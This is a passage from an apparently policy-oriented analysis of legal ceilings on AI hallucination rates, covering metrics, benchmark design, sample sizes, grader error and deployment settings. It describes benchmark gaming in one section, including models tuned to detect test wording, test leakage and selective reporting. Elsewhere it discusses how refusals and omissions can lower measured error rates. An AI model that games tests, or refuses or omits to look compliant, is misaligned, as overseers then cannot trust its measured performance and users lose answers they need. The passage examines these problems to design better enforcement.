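The case for a ceiling also depends on how often people would be wrong without the tool. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a *Science* study that compared Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

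If those emergency figures held in practice, driving people away from the tool could do a lot of harm. For example, a ceiling might cut the tool's wrong diagnoses from 20% to 15% but make it more expensive. If everyone who gave it up saw a physician who was wrong 53% of the time, the ceiling would cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevented if more than about 13% of users left.

Simulated cases can't settle this. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them badly or never come back for tests. A generalist can refer a very hard case to a specialist. Cases published in journals tend to involve real, unusual illnesses, whereas many people who consult a chatbot have nothing serious, and for them the main risk may be a false alarm. The harm from a wrong diagnosis also depends on whether anyone acts on it.

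The Microsoft study also tested the system by itself, while most patients would have to use a chatbot themselves. The trial of older chatbots mentioned earlier found no benefit for their users. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes an experiment in which an AI system scored higher alone than people did with its help, because they sometimes accepted its bad advice and overrode its good advice. A regulator should therefore compare people who have the tool with people who don't, rather than compare the tool with a professional. The Pakistani trial can't provide that comparison because every physician in it could consult ChatGPT.

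People without a chatbot are often wrong too, but they may be more aware of it. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered 66% of yes-or-no questions correctly and thought they had got 70% right. Language models with similar accuracy were much more overconfident. Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test after a new study* describes an experiment by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research that used questions the AI was likely to get wrong. Without AI, people said "I don't know" almost half the time. With it, most accepted its suggestion even when it was wrong, and they became more confident but no more accurate. People who realize they don't know the answer have a reason to ask a doctor or a lawyer.

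That is little comfort to a tenant who can't afford a lawyer. To test whether a legal chatbot helps such tenants, researchers could give some of them access to one, leave others with the help they would normally get, and compare how many in each group keep their homes. Counting the invented cases in the tenants' filings wouldn't show whether the chatbot helped them.

The table shows how much evidence these studies provide on the four inputs in each domain. "Unknown" means none of them provides a usable figure.

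| Domain | Awareness (ρ) | Willingness to pay (w) | Harm to others (ζ) | Going without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Unknown | Unknown | Minimum only, from court decisions | Unknown |
| Medical advice | Unknown, but measured effect of planted errors on physicians | Unknown | Unknown | Measured in simulated cases and with older chatbots |
| News and factual questions | Unknown, but measured overestimates of accuracy | Unknown | Incidents and some error rates, no cost | Measured only on hard questions |
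| Brainstorming | Unknown | Unknown, probably low | Unknown, probably low | Unknown |

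## Can a hallucination rate be measured well enough to enforce?

A regulator can measure a hallucination rate well enough to catch a tool that is far over the limit. It is much harder to tell a tool that hallucinates in 2.5% of answers from one that does so in 3%. The regulator also has to decide what to count before testing.

### One set of answers, three rates

Suppose three models face the same 100 questions. Model A gets 70 right and 18 wrong, and abstains on 12. B gets 40 right and 6 wrong, and abstains on 54. C gets 90 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 2.

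| Model | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Wrong answers as a share of attempts | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| C | 8% | 8% | 80% |

The ranking changes with each column. B ranks best in two because it declines more than half of the questions. C gets the most questions right but ranks worst in the last column because it guesses on eight of the ten questions it can't answer.

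Someone who has just received an answer would want the share of attempts, because it is the chance that the answer is wrong. The share of all questions determines how many errors a user meets in a month, so it fits Lu's formula best. The last column shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, which is useful to a developer but a poor basis for a ceiling. If model A learned the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, users would get ten more right answers and no more wrong ones, yet its rate in that column would rise from 60% to 90%.

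The regulator also has to choose between counting answers and counting the claims inside them. Aigazine, an online magazine, summarises OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, in which 0.8% of claims were incorrect but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The two figures are compatible because an answer with seven claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, has a 5.5% chance of containing an error. A 3% ceiling would allow this model if it applied to claims and ban it if it applied to answers.

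### What the main tests count

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It asks short questions on 42 topics, including law and health. The models can't search the web, and they are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. Another AI model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The company divides the number of incorrect answers by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, as in the last column above, and calls the result the hallucination rate, though "guess rate" would be a clearer name.

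In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting at which the model reasons longest. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. High is the top setting for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

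These rates don't show how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use. Of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to 59%, which does not mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Only one model got more questions right. The questions are also meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answer, and most people who use a chatbot for work let it search.

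Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With that and the guess rate, one can work out the other rates for the October models. (The share of attempts leaves out partly correct answers.)

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
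| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 21% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

Here Argon has the lowest error rate in every column and also the fewest right answers. Other pairs of models change rank, as A, B and C do. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a guess rate of 26% and GPT-5 at high effort had 81%. But Haiku got 16% of questions right, against 39% for GPT-5, so about 58% of Haiku's attempts and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* leaderboard in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guess rate, 1%. It is a tiny model that presumably declines almost every question it can't answer correctly.

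A developer's own test can give a very different number for the same model. Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's guess rate at 51% when OpenAI released it, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests showed a large improvement, but a 10% ceiling would have allowed GPT-6 Astra under OpenAI's test and banned it under Artificial Analysis's.

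Other short-answer tests show the same effect of abstention. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both got 38.8% of questions right at the first stage of marking. Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 59%, and the difference was almost entirely due to Llama declining to answer more often. Claude Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to 12.1% of questions in a deliberately hard multilingual test and said it was unsure on 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's report on the model. If the rest were right, 27% of the answers it attempted were wrong.

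*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist, so abstaining is the right response. Hallucination rates for the main models ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3. Rates also depended on how the question was worded. The models hallucinated 33% of the time when asked what a made-up concept meant, and 16% of the time when asked whether it existed.

Faithfulness tests give the model a document and check whether its summary or answer is supported by it. A true statement that isn't in the document counts as an error, but a mistake copied from the document does not. Models can fail even when everything they need is in the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. Faithfulness tests are closer to what a legal research tool does, which is to look up cases and then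 describe them. But a tool could describe a case accurately and still mislead a lawyer if a higher court had since overruled it.

A regulator that wants separate ceilings for law and medicine needs a separate test for each. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable model in law, while Grok 4 led in health. But their legal questions are not much like the ones lawyers ask. One example asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case, and a lawyer with a research tool would look that up.

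OpenAI has tested its models on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a website that tracks companies' claims. That reduction could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, so it doesn't show whether the model would meet a 3% ceiling.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

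Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing raises a model's expected score even when it is only 30% sure of the answer. The tenth test allows partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They argue that adding a separate hallucination test won't change much while the scores that developers compete on still reward guessing.

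They propose stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would be to answer only if more than t confident, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. For a model that is 95% sure, the expected gain from answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. At 80% sure, the expected loss is 1 point, so it should abstain. Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, also took off marks for wrong answers.

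A regulator could use this method. With t at 0.97, a wrong answer loses about 32 points, and a model with accurate confidence estimates will answer only when the chance of an error is below 3%. A plain ceiling penalises wrong answers but gives no credit for right ones, which is the opposite of the fault in an ordinary test.

### How many answers must the regulator check?

A model that errs once in 1,000 answers has about a 5% chance of giving 3,000 answers without an error. A regulator that checks 3,000 answers and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it finds a single error, it needs to check about 4,700 answers in total to reach the same conclusion.

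With a higher ceiling, the number of test answers needed depends mostly on how close the tool's hallucination rate is to the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 3%, and the regulator wants at most a 5% chance of approving a tool whose true rate is exactly 3% and an 80% chance of approving a tool that complies.

| True hallucination rate | Answers needed to show that it is below 3% |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
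| 2% | about 1,600 |
| 2.5% | about 6,800 |
| 2.8% | about 44,000 |

The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. That would be enough to approve a tool with a 2% hallucination rate, but not one with a 2.5% rate, and only if all the questions covered the same domain. Spread evenly over six domains, they would give 500 questions each. A tool that got 15 of 500 legal questions wrong would have a measured rate of 3%, but its true rate could be from about 1.7% to 4.9%. Jackson and colleagues likewise warn against drawing conclusions about single domains from the 600 questions they published.

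If the ceiling applies only to questions the model attempts, the regulator has to ask more questions, because declined questions don't count toward the sample. Model B attempts 46% of questions, so the regulator would have to ask almost 15,000 to get 6,800 answers.

Running the same questions again doesn't help much. Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times on several models and found that the scores hardly changed, which is why they run it only once. But the scores might change with a different set of questions, and a legal ceiling is meant to cover all the questions users might ask.

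The table assumes that the vendor has to prove compliance. If the regulator has to prove a violation instead, a small test favours the vendor. A 500-question test would catch a tool with a 4% hallucination rate only about three times in ten. Vendors that bear the burden of proof will aim well below the limit, as firms do in Chen and Serfes's model when inspections are inaccurate, so a 3% ceiling would work more like a 2% one. The regulator should allow for this when it sets the ceiling.

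### When the grader is wrong

Checking 6,800 answers by hand is expensive, so most large tests use an AI model as the grader. When hallucinations are rare, even a small error rate in the grader can produce more false detections than real ones. Suppose a tool hallucinates in 1% of answers, and the grader catches all of these but also wrongly fails 2% of the correct answers. The measured rate is then 1% + 2% × 99%, or about 3%, and two thirds of the apparent hallucinations are the grader's mistakes.

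The regulator could subtract the grader's errors if it knew exactly how often they happened. But if it knows only that the grader wrongly fails between 1% and 3% of correct answers, a measured hallucination rate of 3% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to 2%. A larger sample doesn't remove this uncertainty.

It would be better to have experts check every answer the grader fails, which in this example is only about 200 of 6,800. They would also have to check a sample of the answers that passed, because Kalai and colleagues note that AI graders sometimes accept a confident but incorrect answer.

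Vendors would probably go to court over marking disputes that could lose them their market. Under the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, "1.5" is incorrect when the full version number is 1.5.0, though few users would call that a hallucination. The grader is a Google model, chosen because its marks agreed best with those of human graders, but a competitor of Google's might object. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped to write the questions, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge could favour related models. Artificial Analysis (2026) also revised ambiguous and erroneous questions for the current version. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, a tool that made no mistakes would still be marked wrong on 1% of the questions, which is a third of what a 3% ceiling allows.

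### True statements that mislead

An answer can do harm without containing a false statement. Health professionals in Zhou and colleagues' focus groups said that advice to someone with a violent partner should always put a safety plan first, and that leaving it out is harmful. Exaggerating the benefits of opioids can make a patient overlook the risks. The format can also mislead, because readers may assume a list is in order of importance when it isn't.

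Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define hallucination much more broadly, to include oversimplifying, flattering the user and giving a false impression that experts agree. They criticise regulators for relying so heavily on accuracy, and describe an "accuracy paradox" in which people trust a system more and check it less as it becomes more accurate, so the remaining distortions may do more damage.

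For example, suppose a tool's hallucination rate falls from 10% to 5%, and its users, now more trusting, catch only 50% of the errors instead of 80%. Uncaught errors then rise from 2% of answers to 2.5%. Li and colleagues argue this conceptually and don't measure whether it happens, but Yazan and colleagues found that people who trust chatbots check them less, which is consistent with the argument. Li and colleagues want regulators to require clear signs of uncertainty, among other things, in addition to accuracy.

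But their definition is too broad for a ceiling. Two graders can usually agree on whether a case exists, but they will often disagree about whether an answer is oversimplified, and graders' mistakes already matter a great deal when the hallucination rate is only a few percent.

Omissions are harder to set aside, because a ceiling could cause them. Suppose a tool's answers contain ten claims each, and each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong. Almost 10% of answers will then contain an error. If the vendor cuts the answers to three claims, the rate drops to just under 3% and the tool complies, although each claim is still as likely to be wrong and the answers omit most of what they used to include. Developers can also lose detail without meaning to. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts on a test of questions about code, and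 its score fell by 14 points.

A regulator could check for omissions with a list of points that a good answer must include. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, works roughly this way. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item, and in October 2026 the best model passed 33% of the time. Because an answer can fail for being incomplete, the 67% failure rate is not a hallucination rate, and the regulator would need a separate limit for this kind of test.

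### Should every error count the same?

Li and colleagues mention that ChatGPT falsely said a Norwegian man had murdered his children, and that Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about claiming a discount after the flight. Each error adds one to a simple count of hallucinations.

A ceiling can therefore ban the less harmful of two tools. Suppose a wrong page number costs a lawyer $1 and an invented case costs $500. A tool that gives the wrong page number in 4% of answers costs lawyers $4 per 100 answers, and one that invents a case in 0.5% of answers costs them $250. A 3% ceiling would ban the first tool and allow the second.

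The regulator could instead limit the average harm per answer, which is also what Lu's formula implies. Kalai and colleagues think penalties based on real harm would be ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the people using it. The evidence above supports them, since nobody has good figures for how much harm even the average error in a domain does.

A cruder method would set one limit for minor errors and a much lower one for serious errors, such as invented cases or dangerous doses. Graders would only have to sort errors into two groups. But serious errors are rare, so the regulator would need a large sample to measure them. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, it would need at least the 3,000 answers calculated earlier.

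What counts as an error also varies by domain. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing code. In brainstorming, a suggestion that doesn't work is hardly a hallucination, so counting wrong answers would not measure hallucination.

### Tuning a model to the test

Companies sometimes design products to pass a test rather than to work well in use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

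An AI vendor could do something similar quite easily. AA-Omniscience's instructions to models are public, and few users would phrase a request the same way, so a vendor could train a model to be unusually cautious whenever a prompt contains that wording.

Test questions can also leak into training data, which makes the measured rate too low. If a fifth of the questions were in a tool's training data and it answers all of those correctly, a true rate of 3.75% will be measured as 3%. This can happen by accident, because anything published on the web can end up in training data.

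Vendors can also run a test several times and report the best result. A tool with a true hallucination rate of 3.5% has about a one in three chance of scoring 3% or less on 500 questions. If the vendor runs the test five times, with new questions each time, the chance of getting at least one such score is about 86%.

Developers' own figures can be unsettled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later, then 4.2% again by the next day. OpenAI said it had made corrections so that the numbers reflected its best estimate, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and set-up. Variation of that size hardly matters for a score of 80%, but it is about as large as a 3% ceiling. Two Stanford researchers,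 Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI didn't disclose how many questions the hallucination test contained.

The changes don't prove that OpenAI manipulated the test, and some of its other revisions favoured competitors. Meta's case looks worse. In 2025 it denied reports that it had inflated Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version that the public couldn't use. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

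A regulator could prevent much of this by testing the public version itself with secret questions and deciding in advance which run counts. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave unpublished questions more weight in its overall index "to prevent gaming", and by late October, tests with private questions or withheld answers made up 60% of the index. The new version of AA-Omniscience also dropped questions that were in the public set or had become too easy.

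To test a model that runs on the vendor's computers, the regulator has to send its secret questions there, so it should assume that the vendor can keep copies. It therefore needs new questions for each round of testing. Jackson and colleagues use an AI system to write questions from authoritative sources, which makes it practical to replace them often.

However, new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a tool could exceed the legal ceiling without having changed. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, models scored 2 points lower on average. The regulator could run a few reference models on both old and new questions and adjust for the difference in difficulty.

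### Testing answers that people really receive

Testing models on questions from real users would solve the problem of artificial tests, and vendors could prepare only by improving the product. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance in cases flagged by users. These cases help check whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but they can't give an overall hallucination rate because users flag only the errors they notice. The sample would miss a flawed but plausible legal argument that nobody questioned.

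A random sample of conversations would include those errors. It would also include patients' medical histories and confidential discussions with lawyers, so the regulator would need consent or a way to remove identifying details. The sample would also have no answer key. If an expert took 15 minutes to check each answer at $100 an hour, 6,800 answers would cost $170,000 for each tool and domain. A large vendor could afford that, but a small one might not.

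Real-world rates also depend on who the users are. Suppose that tool P hallucinates on 2% of easy legal questions and 10% of hard ones, and tool Q on 3% and 12%. If P's users are specialists and half of their questions are hard, while only a tenth of the questions from Q's users are, P's overall rate is 6% and Q's is 3.9%. A 5% ceiling would then ban P, the better tool on both kinds of question. The regulator could avoid this by sorting the questions by difficulty and calculating both tools' overall rates for the same mix.

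A reasonable compromise would be to use secret questions for approval, then check a smaller random sample of real conversations to see whether approved tools hallucinate about as often in use. A large gap would suggest that the vendor had tuned the tool to the test, or that the test questions were unlike what people ask. Differences in the tool's settings or access to search can also cause a gap, so the regulator would have to test the tool as customers receive it.

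### A joint limit on errors and abstentions

Since a vendor can meet almost any ceiling by refusing to answer, the regulator could also limit abstentions. Suppose a tool may answer at most 10% of all questions wrongly and abstain on at most 20%. Of the three models at the start, only C passes, because A makes too many errors and B abstains too often. Together, the limits guarantee that at least 70% of questions are answered correctly. Artificial Analysis similarly counts the share of right answers and the guess rate separately in its overall index.

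The abstention limit matters because refusals are common. In *KGHaluBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini declined about half of the questions, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. On questions this hard, a 20% limit would ban tools that rarely refuse in everyday use. The regulator would have to set both limits for a particular set of questions and reconsider them when the questions changed.

When a lawyer asks about a case that doesn't exist, the tool should say it can't find it, and a limit on abstentions shouldn't count that answer against the vendor. The regulator could mix made-up cases with real ones in the test and treat abstention as the right answer to the made-up ones. This would also show whether a tool recognises made-up cases or just abstains often. In *PhantomBench*, the models that most often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain on real ones, so a low hallucination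 rate on invented cases alone could just mean that a tool refuses a lot.

A refusal is also more useful when it tells the user where to find the answer, as *KGHaluBench* recommends. A tenant who gets the phone number of a free legal advice service is better off than one who gets only an apology. The regulator could give partial credit for such referrals if a grader checks that the service exists.

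Finally, a vendor might disguise guesses as abstentions. In one example in AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, which counts as not attempting the question. If the limit covered only wrong answers, a vendor could put "I'm not certain, but" in front of every guess. Under a joint limit, those answers would use up the allowance for abstentions.

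## What if a model's quality is not fixed when it is sold?

Lu treats the market as a list of products, each with one price and one hallucination rate. A single quality figure works fairly well for refrigerators, since a given model uses about the same amount of electricity in any kitchen. But a language model's hallucination rate can vary with its settings, the topic, the language and the length of the conversation, and the vendor can change the model after the customer has paid.

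### One model, many rates

Web search can greatly reduce a model's hallucination rate. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) started conversations with language models from 950 hard questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming, and told the models to cite sources for their factual claims. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. Programming answers had a separate check for made-up packages and functions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. A ceiling between those figures would allow the model only with search on.

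Many vendors also let customers choose how long a model reasons before it answers. Fan and colleagues found that switching reasoning on reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning did not always reduce them further. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) gives models an average hallucination score in each of eight medical specialties. When GPT-5's reasoning effort was raised from minimal to medium, its score worsened from 0.067 to 0.090 in dermatology and improved from 0.091 to 0.075 in oncology. The margins of error overlap, so both changes could be chance. Still, a regulator can't test only the lowest setting and assume that the others are better.

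Most tests ask one question at a time, but people use models in conversations. Fan and colleagues found more hallucinations in later answers, because early mistakes carry over. *PHRBench* (2026) found that in several scientific fields, models gave worse final answers after reading hallucinated background text than after reading true text. Suppose a tool hallucinates in 5% of answers until its first mistake, and in 15% from then on. There is a 37% chance that it makes a mistake before its tenth answer, so the tenth answer has an 8.7% chance of containing a hallucination, compared with the 5% that a test of single questions would report.

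The topic may matter most. Fan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% even without search on LongFact, which tests subjects the web covers well. On the team's own questions, many about obscure details, GPT-5.2 still had a rate of about 30% with reasoning and search. The two tests differ in other ways, so the topics don't explain the whole gap.

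A model's quality also depends on the language it is used in. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on questions about voting in ten American states and found that 12% of the English answers were wrong or outdated, compared with 18% of the Spanish ones. The share of answers that were both accurate and complete was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. This gap was only 7 points for GPT-5.5 but more than 20 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a regulator couldn't test in English and apply the same correction to every model.

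### Which Claude did the election test measure?

The October election test that NPR reported in November 2026 shows how a dispute about settings can arise. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good hired a firm to ask seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, common voter questions copied word for word from Google's search suggestions. About 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Such errors appeared in about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

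According to NPR, Anthropic objected that the testers ran part of the test through its developer interface, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The testers replied that they had got similar results on the web interface.

The objection is reasonable in principle. De la Fuente and colleagues also used developer interfaces for five of their six models, and warn that these may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards that vendors add to consumer apps. But if the web results really were comparable, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate.

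A regulator would want to know both rates anyway. Claude's website has Anthropic's safeguards, but a local newspaper's chatbot that uses Claude through the developer interface may have only the safeguards the newspaper added.

The test also found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A ceiling that counted only wrong answers would not include this gap.

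### When the vendor or the customer changes the model

Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so Copilot's error rate in the test may already be out of date. The chatbots in the election study also changed noticeably during the campaign. Over the whole study, they cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October alone they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. This shift doesn't show whether their answers got better or worse.

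Some services also choose between models for each question. Suppose a legal chatbot sends some questions to a small model that hallucinates in 6% of answers and the rest to a large one that does so in 2%. If each gets half the questions, the overall rate is 4%. If the vendor runs short of computing power in a busy week and sends nine tenths to the small model, the rate rises to 5.6%. The service would then exceed a 5% ceiling that it had met before, although neither model has changed.

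Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own material, as Lu's buyers do. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a model more reliable. In *PhantomBench*, models specialised in law or medicine were often worse than smaller general ones at abstaining when asked about invented terms, though they may well know more about real law or medicine. Lu's ceiling applies to the model that the business chooses, before fine-tuning, so it would not exclude a tool that fine-tuning had made worse.

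A regulator could require a short test after every change. Suppose it has approved a tool with a 2% hallucination rate. After each update it checks 500 answers, and it orders a full retest if 16 or more contain hallucinations. It will detect a rise to 4% about 85% of the time, and will order an unnecessary retest after about one in twenty updates that leave the rate at 2%. Because vendors might not report every update, the regulator should run some of these checks unannounced.

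### Will resellers check the answers anyway?

A vendor that can change quality after the sale can also cut corners. In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, Engin Iyidogan and Ali Özkes ask what would stop it. Their resellers buy answers from a language model, check them and sell them on. Customers can see which model a reseller uses and what it charges, but not how much checking it does. The hallucination rate is

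h = h₀ · exp(−βe)

where h₀ is the model's own rate, e is the reseller's checking effort, and β measures how well checking works. Each extra unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining hallucinations but costs more than the last.

Customers leave for good after a hallucination, so a reseller who skips the checks risks losing their future payments. Customers with more at stake value accuracy more, so resellers check more when these customers make up a larger share of the market. If this is right, competition will lead resellers to check legal and medical tools more carefully than brainstorming tools, and nobody needs to set a ceiling for each domain.

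In a numerical example, a correct answer is worth 1 to a low-stakes user and 3 to a high-stakes user, while the loss from a hallucination is 1.5 and 10, respectively. Resellers can use a cheap model that hallucinates in 20% of answers or a more expensive one that does so in 13%. With β at 0.70, effort levels off at about 1.97, where the paper mistakenly puts the hallucination rate below 2%. The formula gives 0.20 × exp(−0.70 × 1.97), or 5.0%, for the cheap model and 3.3% for the expensive one. Reaching 2% would multiply the cost of checking by about 2.8 with the cheap model and 1.8 with the expensive one. At the corrected rates, neither model would meet a 3% ceiling, although a market with the rate the paper reports would already meet it.

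Effort probably levels off because of the low-stakes users. Each reseller offers a single contract that both groups must accept. With the cheap model and an effort of 1.97, a reseller has to charge about 0.87 to have enough future profit to protect. The answer is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1.5 to a low-stakes user, which is also about 0.87, so the higher price needed to support more checking would drive these users away. If resellers served only high-stakes users, the same equations would give a rate of about 3.4%, using the expensive model. Lawyers might therefore do better with their own tool than with a general chatbot whose price also has to suit low-stakes users.

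All this depends on users noticing hallucinations. Suppose they notice only one in ten, and the other nine do just as much harm. A reseller then risks much less by skipping the checks, and needs a far bigger profit to make honesty worthwhile. With the most checking that low-stakes users would pay for, the cheap model's hallucination rate is about 11.5% instead of 5.0%.

Users would also have to leave when they notice an error. At a 5% rate, the average customer in the model leaves after 20 answers. Real users seem more forgiving, since most of the regular AI users that Warren and colleagues surveyed remembered getting an inaccurate answer in the past month. Resellers also gain nothing from preventing harm to courts or opponents unless their customers care about it.

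The argument for leaving a domain to the market is strongest where users discover errors quickly. A program that calls a made-up function usually fails when someone runs it, so programmers soon learn which tools to avoid. But a patient who gets bad advice about a slowly progressing disease may take years to find out that it was bad.

### Should a ceiling bind the model or the service?

The example also shows how a ceiling on models could backfire. A 15% limit would ban the cheap model and allow the expensive one. But a reseller who checks the cheap model's answers carefully delivers a rate of 5%, while one who sells the expensive model's answers unchecked delivers 13%. A ceiling should apply to the deployed service that people use, which includes the model and its instructions, search tools, settings and human checks.

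The drawback is that many services would need testing. Only a few companies develop leading models, but a great many businesses build on them, and each business would pay about $170,000, by the earlier estimate, for experts to check 6,800 answers. The developer could instead pay to test one standard configuration, with fixed instructions and search switched on. A small business could rely on the result if it used this configuration unchanged, but would have to test again if it fine-tuned the model or removed the search tool.

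Under this rule, Anthropic would be responsible for Claude's website, and the newspaper would be responsible for its own election chatbot. For models with open weights, whoever offers the finished tool to the public would be responsible. The ceiling wouldn't apply to a lawyer who runs a model on an office computer, because the lawyer doesn't offer it to anyone.

The regulator also has to decide which settings to test. If customers can turn search off, the vendor should have to either meet the ceiling with search off too or keep search on for legal questions. Otherwise a vendor could pass the test with an expensive setting and sell a cheap one by default.

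### When a general chatbot gets a medical question

Lu writes about specialised tools, but people also take medical, legal and voting questions to general-purpose chatbots. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of American Claude.ai conversations are about elections or voting. Even if a third of these contained an error, they would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the chatbot's overall rate, so a ceiling on that rate would do almost nothing for voters. Random sampling wouldn't work well either. At one answer per conversation, the regulator would need more than 300,000 conversations to collect the 1,600 election answers needed to show that a 2% rate is below 3%.

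It would be better to choose the ceiling by the type of question than by the vendor's stated purpose, because a vendor could otherwise avoid the medical ceiling by displaying a notice that its chatbot isn't a doctor. The regulator would put medical questions to every chatbot that answers them and apply the medical ceiling to the hallucination rate it measures. A vendor that couldn't comply could have its chatbot decline medical questions, though this helps users only if they have a better source of answers.

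To comply without making every answer expensive, a chatbot has to identify which questions need extra care. In the earlier two-domain example, the ceilings were 3% for legal research and 10% for brainstorming. A general chatbot might meet them with a careful mode that costs $30 a month and a quick one that costs $9. If it wrongly sends a tenth of legal questions to the quick mode, its legal rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 10%, or 3.7%. To get back to 3%, the careful mode would have to reach 2.2%, which costs about $40 a month. If the chatbot misdirected three tenths of legal questions, errors on those questions alone would use up the whole 3%, and no careful mode could make up for it.

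Some questions belong to two domains. A tenant who asks whether mould causes asthma may be planning to see a doctor or to sue the landlord. Applying the stricter ceiling would be safer, but it would probably cause more refusals.

Hallucination scores also vary within medicine. On the clinical cases mentioned earlier, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score was 0.060 in neurology and 0.142 in radiology, a gap well outside the margins of error. Radiology makes up 62% of the cases in the eight specialties, which raises the overall average to 0.118. It would be 0.090 if each specialty counted equally. The regulator could therefore change which tools pass a medical ceiling by changing the mix of cases, so the mix should reflect what patients or doctors actually ask the tool.

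### How quickly would a ceiling go out of date?

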